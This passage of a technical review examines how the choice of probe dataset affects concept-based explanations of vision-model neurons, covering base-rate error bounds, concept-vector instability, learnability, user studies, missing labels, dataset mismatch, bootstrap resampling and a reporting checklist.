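A low base rate also makes a score less certain. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give limits on the error for several measures. For AUC, with n images and a base rate of ρ, the measured score has a probability of at least 1 − δ of being within this distance of the true score:

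√( ln(2/δ) / (2nρ(1 − ρ)) )

The true score is the one that an unlimited supply of similar images would give. With δ at 0.05, the measured score for "dog" can be up to 0.04 from the true score on PASCAL and up to 0.14 on ADE20K, even though ADE20K has nearly twice as many images. These are worst-case limits, so the usual error is smaller.

Some measures that fail for rare concepts work for common ones. In simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues, adding false labels to a concept that appeared in more than 10% of the images noticeably lowered the scores from nearly every measure. A measure could therefore be suitable for testing "dog" on PASCAL but not on ADE20K.

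### Concept vectors with little in common

Ramaswamy and colleagues also fitted two concept vectors, one on ADE20K and one on PASCAL, for each of 32 words that applied to more than 1% of the images. The vectors identified their concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20K and 0.88 on PASCAL, but the two vectors for the same word pointed in very different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged about 0.09 across the values in the appendix (the main text gives 0.078). It ranged from −0.02 for "rock" to 0.27 for "ceiling".

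Two random directions in this 512-unit layer typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so most of the pairs were only slightly more alike than random ones.

The low similarity between the two vectors does not show that the network represents a ceiling in two different ways. Suppose two units are both active on every picture with a table and on no others. A vector that uses only one unit and a vector that uses only the other would both identify tables perfectly, yet their similarity would be 0. A more direct test is to fit the vector on ADE20K and measure how well it identifies the concept in PASCAL. If it identifies the concept well there, the low similarity matters much less.

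Some of the difference may also be due to chance. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how a vector changes when researchers keep the same concept examples but draw new random pictures for comparison. They proved that when the number of random pictures, N, is large enough, the vector's variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/N. Experiments on the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" in a ResNet-50 followed this pattern.

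Researchers report the share of a class's pictures for which a step along the vector raises the class score. Using more random pictures does not always make this share more stable. If the step barely changes a picture's class score, a tiny change in the vector can determine whether that picture is counted. Wenkmann and Garreau found that averaging over several runs reduces this variation.

Neither remedy removes a systematic difference between two datasets. To measure how much of the difference is due to chance, a researcher can fit one vector to each half of ADE20K and compare the similarity of those two vectors with the similarity of a vector fitted to ADE20K and one fitted to PASCAL.

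### Concepts that are harder to learn than the scenes

If "toilet" and "shower" explain why a scene classifier recognises bathrooms, we might expect toilets and showers to be easier to recognise than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear probes for Broden's concepts on the activations of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They compared how well the probes recognised the concepts with how well the scene classifier recognised its 365 classes.

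Because ordinary average precision favours common concepts, they used a normalised version. It calculates precision, the share of a probe's positive answers that are correct, as if every concept had the same base rate. With that rate set to r, precision at a given threshold is:

r × hit rate / (r × hit rate + (1 − r) × false-alarm rate)

For Broden, r is set to 1/365, the fraction of images each scene class would have if all classes were equally common. A probe that finds 80% of the images with a concept and wrongly accepts 1% of the others would have a normalised precision of 18%, whether the concept was common or rare.

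The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. The gap was wider for the bird dataset CUB, where the median was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species.

The researchers then looked at explanations from a method that breaks a decision down into a weighted sum of concept vectors. They picked ten scene classes at random and compared each with the five concepts that had the largest weights. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself. For bathrooms and kitchens, all five were harder:

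| Scene | Its score | Scores of the five concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Bathroom | 43.3 | toilet 39.9, shower 18.8, countertop 12.6, bathtub 11.1, screen door 9.6 |
| Kitchen | 33.9 | work surface 24.8, stove 18.2, cabinet 10.3, refrigerator 8.8, door frame 2.8 |

The comparison favours the scenes because the classifier was trained on Places365, with thousands of photographs per scene, whereas some concept probes had little more than ten positive examples. Using activations from a Places365 network made no significant difference, but the concept probes were still short of examples. A fairer comparison would train the scene probes on equally few pictures.

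A class can also be easier to recognise than any single clue to it. A model that detects toilets, showers and bathtubs unreliably might still recognise bathrooms well by combining those detections. The result gives good reason to doubt explanations that rely on concepts a probe can barely detect, but it does not show that the model ignores those concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe learnability as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

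### How many concepts people can use

The same paper tested how many concepts an explanation can contain before people struggle with it. The researchers recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most saw a photograph with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked those that were present. The ticks determined a score for each of four scenes, and participants then guessed which scene the model had chosen. One group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of concepts.

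| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people found | Median time per image | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The researchers chose pictures for which perfect ticking would always give the right scene, so mistakes in recognising concepts greatly reduced the number of correct guesses. Longer lists took more time and led to more missed concepts, but the share of correct guesses hardly changed. Results also varied widely between people, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points for the guesses, so the small advantage over example pictures is weak evidence.

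When participants chose among explanations with up to 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a maximum of 32. That limit is based mainly on people's preferences, since performance did not drop suddenly at 32. It applies only to the concepts shown to a reader, and the probe dataset may need to contain many more.

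### Concepts missing from the list

A unit can respond consistently to something that no label in the dataset names. If every label scores below the cut-off, the unit counts as uninterpretable. If a related label scores above it, the unit gets that label, and the score doesn't show that a better one was missing.

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) describes a unit in a scene classifier that seemed to respond to shops and shop windows. ADE20K's list of labels included neither, so the unit was labelled "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093, probably because trade names often appear on shop fronts.

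Their remedy uses a segmentation model that can draw masks for any list of words. They added the missing concepts, had the model draw new masks, and searched for labels again. The new explanation included the added concepts and had a higher IoU. A user can't force a label on a unit this way, because the search still keeps only the concepts that fit best.

A longer list gives the search more chances to find a good match by luck, but Yan and colleagues' error limits grow slowly with the length of the list. Going from Broden's 1,197 concepts to 20,000 words widens the limit by only about 12% with δ at 0.05. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing a label on images not used to choose it, which would also expose many lucky matches.

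New masks can change labels for other reasons. La Rosa and Gilpin compared human masks with model-made ones on the same ADE20K images, using the same list of concepts. They divided each unit's activations into five ranges and labelled each range separately. For the highest range, the two kinds of mask led to the same label only 56% of the time. Some differences were minor, such as "CD player" and "video player", but the model also often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines.

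Searching with a language model does not fully solve the problem either. The search by Zaigrajew and colleagues failed to find one unit's concept, which seemed to be graduation clothing. They attribute this partly to the concept being hard to describe, and partly to the starting list of ImageNet class names, which had nothing related to it. When they ran the search for 20 steps instead of 10 on two other networks, it kept finding better labels after the tenth step.

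### Matching the probe images to the training images

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the model's training images, and they suggest a way to measure the resemblance. They retrained the scene classifier's final layer from scratch, using only the probe images and the original model's outputs for them. If the probe images cover the same range of content as the training images, the new layer should reproduce those outputs well.

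It agreed with the original model on 75.7% of answers for ADE20K and 63.7% for PASCAL. Agreement was 89.3% for a bird classifier with photographs from CUB, the dataset it was trained on. This suggests that ADE20K is closer to Places365 than PASCAL is, as we would expect, since some ADE20K photographs come from Places.

The numbers also depend on how much data the new layer learns from. ADE20K has nearly twice as many images as PASCAL, and the bird classifier has 200 classes instead of 365. Repeating the test with samples of the same size would show how much of the 12-point gap between ADE20K and PASCAL comes from the content of the photographs.

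La Rosa and Gilpin tested a much worse mismatch. They used ADE20K's photographs and human masks to label the units of a ResNet-50 trained to name the birds in CUB. The labels for the highest activations included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. The network may well have responded to pool tables, but these labels don't show how it tells birds apart. For comparison, they also used CUB's own photographs with model-made masks and a list of concepts that included bird species, colours and parts.

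One hundred people rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on how many of the concepts were relevant to the task and how many appeared in the active regions. The average rating for relevance was 1.51 with ADE20K and 4.30 with CUB. The averages for appearing in the active regions were much closer, at 3.17 and 3.32. Labels from unsuitable photographs can therefore look accurate to someone who checks only the active regions. The low relevance rating for ADE20K is less surprising, because a concept such as "pool table" doesn't help to identify a bird.

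The training images themselves would be the closest match, but a model may have memorised details of them, so new photographs from the same source are safer. These still can't show how a unit will respond to other kinds of images, so a researcher who wants to know how a bird classifier behaves on street scenes should probe it with street scenes.

### Resampling the probe images

Even within one dataset, a unit's label may depend on which photographs are included. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, CLIP-Dissect labelled the same ResNet-50 unit "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage", depending on how many ImageNet photographs it used, from 100 to 50,000.

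In December 2025, they proposed measuring this instability by bootstrapping, a standard statistical method:

1. Draw images at random from the probe dataset until the sample is as large as the original. An image can be drawn more than once, so each sample leaves out about 37% of the images.
2. Label the unit using this sample.
3. Repeat both steps 100 times, and count how often each label wins.

A program needs to run the images through the network only once, because it can reuse the activations for every sample. For CLIP-Dissect on one network, 100 repetitions added about 30% to the running time.

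Yan and colleagues tested two labelling methods on three networks: ResNet-50, ConvNeXt (a newer CNN) and a vision transformer. The first number in each cell is how often, on average, a unit received its most frequent label. The second is the average number of labels needed to cover 90% of the runs.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 79.2%, 2.1 labels | 91.3%, 1.3 labels | 27.8%, 7.0 labels |
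| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9%, 3.1 labels | 51.2%, 5.9 labels | 53.7%, 5.6 labels |

Which method was more stable depended on the network. Network Dissection was more stable on two of the networks, perhaps because it uses the location of each concept. But on ConvNeXt, it gave its most frequent label barely more than a quarter of the time, so a study that ran it once would often have reported a different label if the sample had been slightly different.

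The researchers also turn the 100 results into a short list of labels for each unit, starting with the most frequent label and adding more until the list covers at least 95 of the results. They then derive a minimum probability that the list contains the right label, assuming that the right concept is among the candidates and that its true score is higher than every other concept's by a fixed margin.

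Let K be the number of runs, t the number that the list covers, and p the chance that a single run picks the wrong label. The right label can be missing from the list only if at least t runs were wrong. If the runs are independent, this gives:

P(right label is on the list) ≥ Σ C(K, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to t − 1

Here C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of K. (The sum printed in the paper stops at K − t − 1, which would give a guarantee of zero when all the runs agree, so the sum here follows the counting argument instead.) Even if each run had a 50% chance of being wrong, 95 wrong runs out of 100 would be almost impossible.

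However, the runs are not really independent, because every sample comes from the same photographs, so the guarantee is weaker than the formula implies. If the dataset contains many pictures that favour a wrong label, most samples will too.

The assumption that the right concept is on the list matters even more. The shop-window unit could be labeled "trade name" in all 100 runs, which would make the label look stable. Resampling ADE20K also never adds PASCAL photographs, so unit 239 could be consistently labeled "pool table" on one dataset and "horse" on the other.

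### What a study should report about its probe dataset

These results suggest that a study should report:

- the source, release and number of the probe images, and whether the model saw any of them in training
- the full list of concepts, including which names the researchers merged or dropped
- the number of images and the share of pixels for each concept, since an overall count of images hides the rare ones
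- which images set the activation threshold, and whether it stayed the same when the researchers changed datasets
- the number and source of the comparison pictures for each concept vector, with the variation between repeated runs
- how well a retrained final layer reproduces the model's answers, with the number of images used to train it
- how often each label won when the researchers resampled the images, and how many units had no label above the cut-off
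- scores on images that played no part in choosing the labels
- results from a second probe dataset with matching concept names, because resampling the first one cannot replace this test
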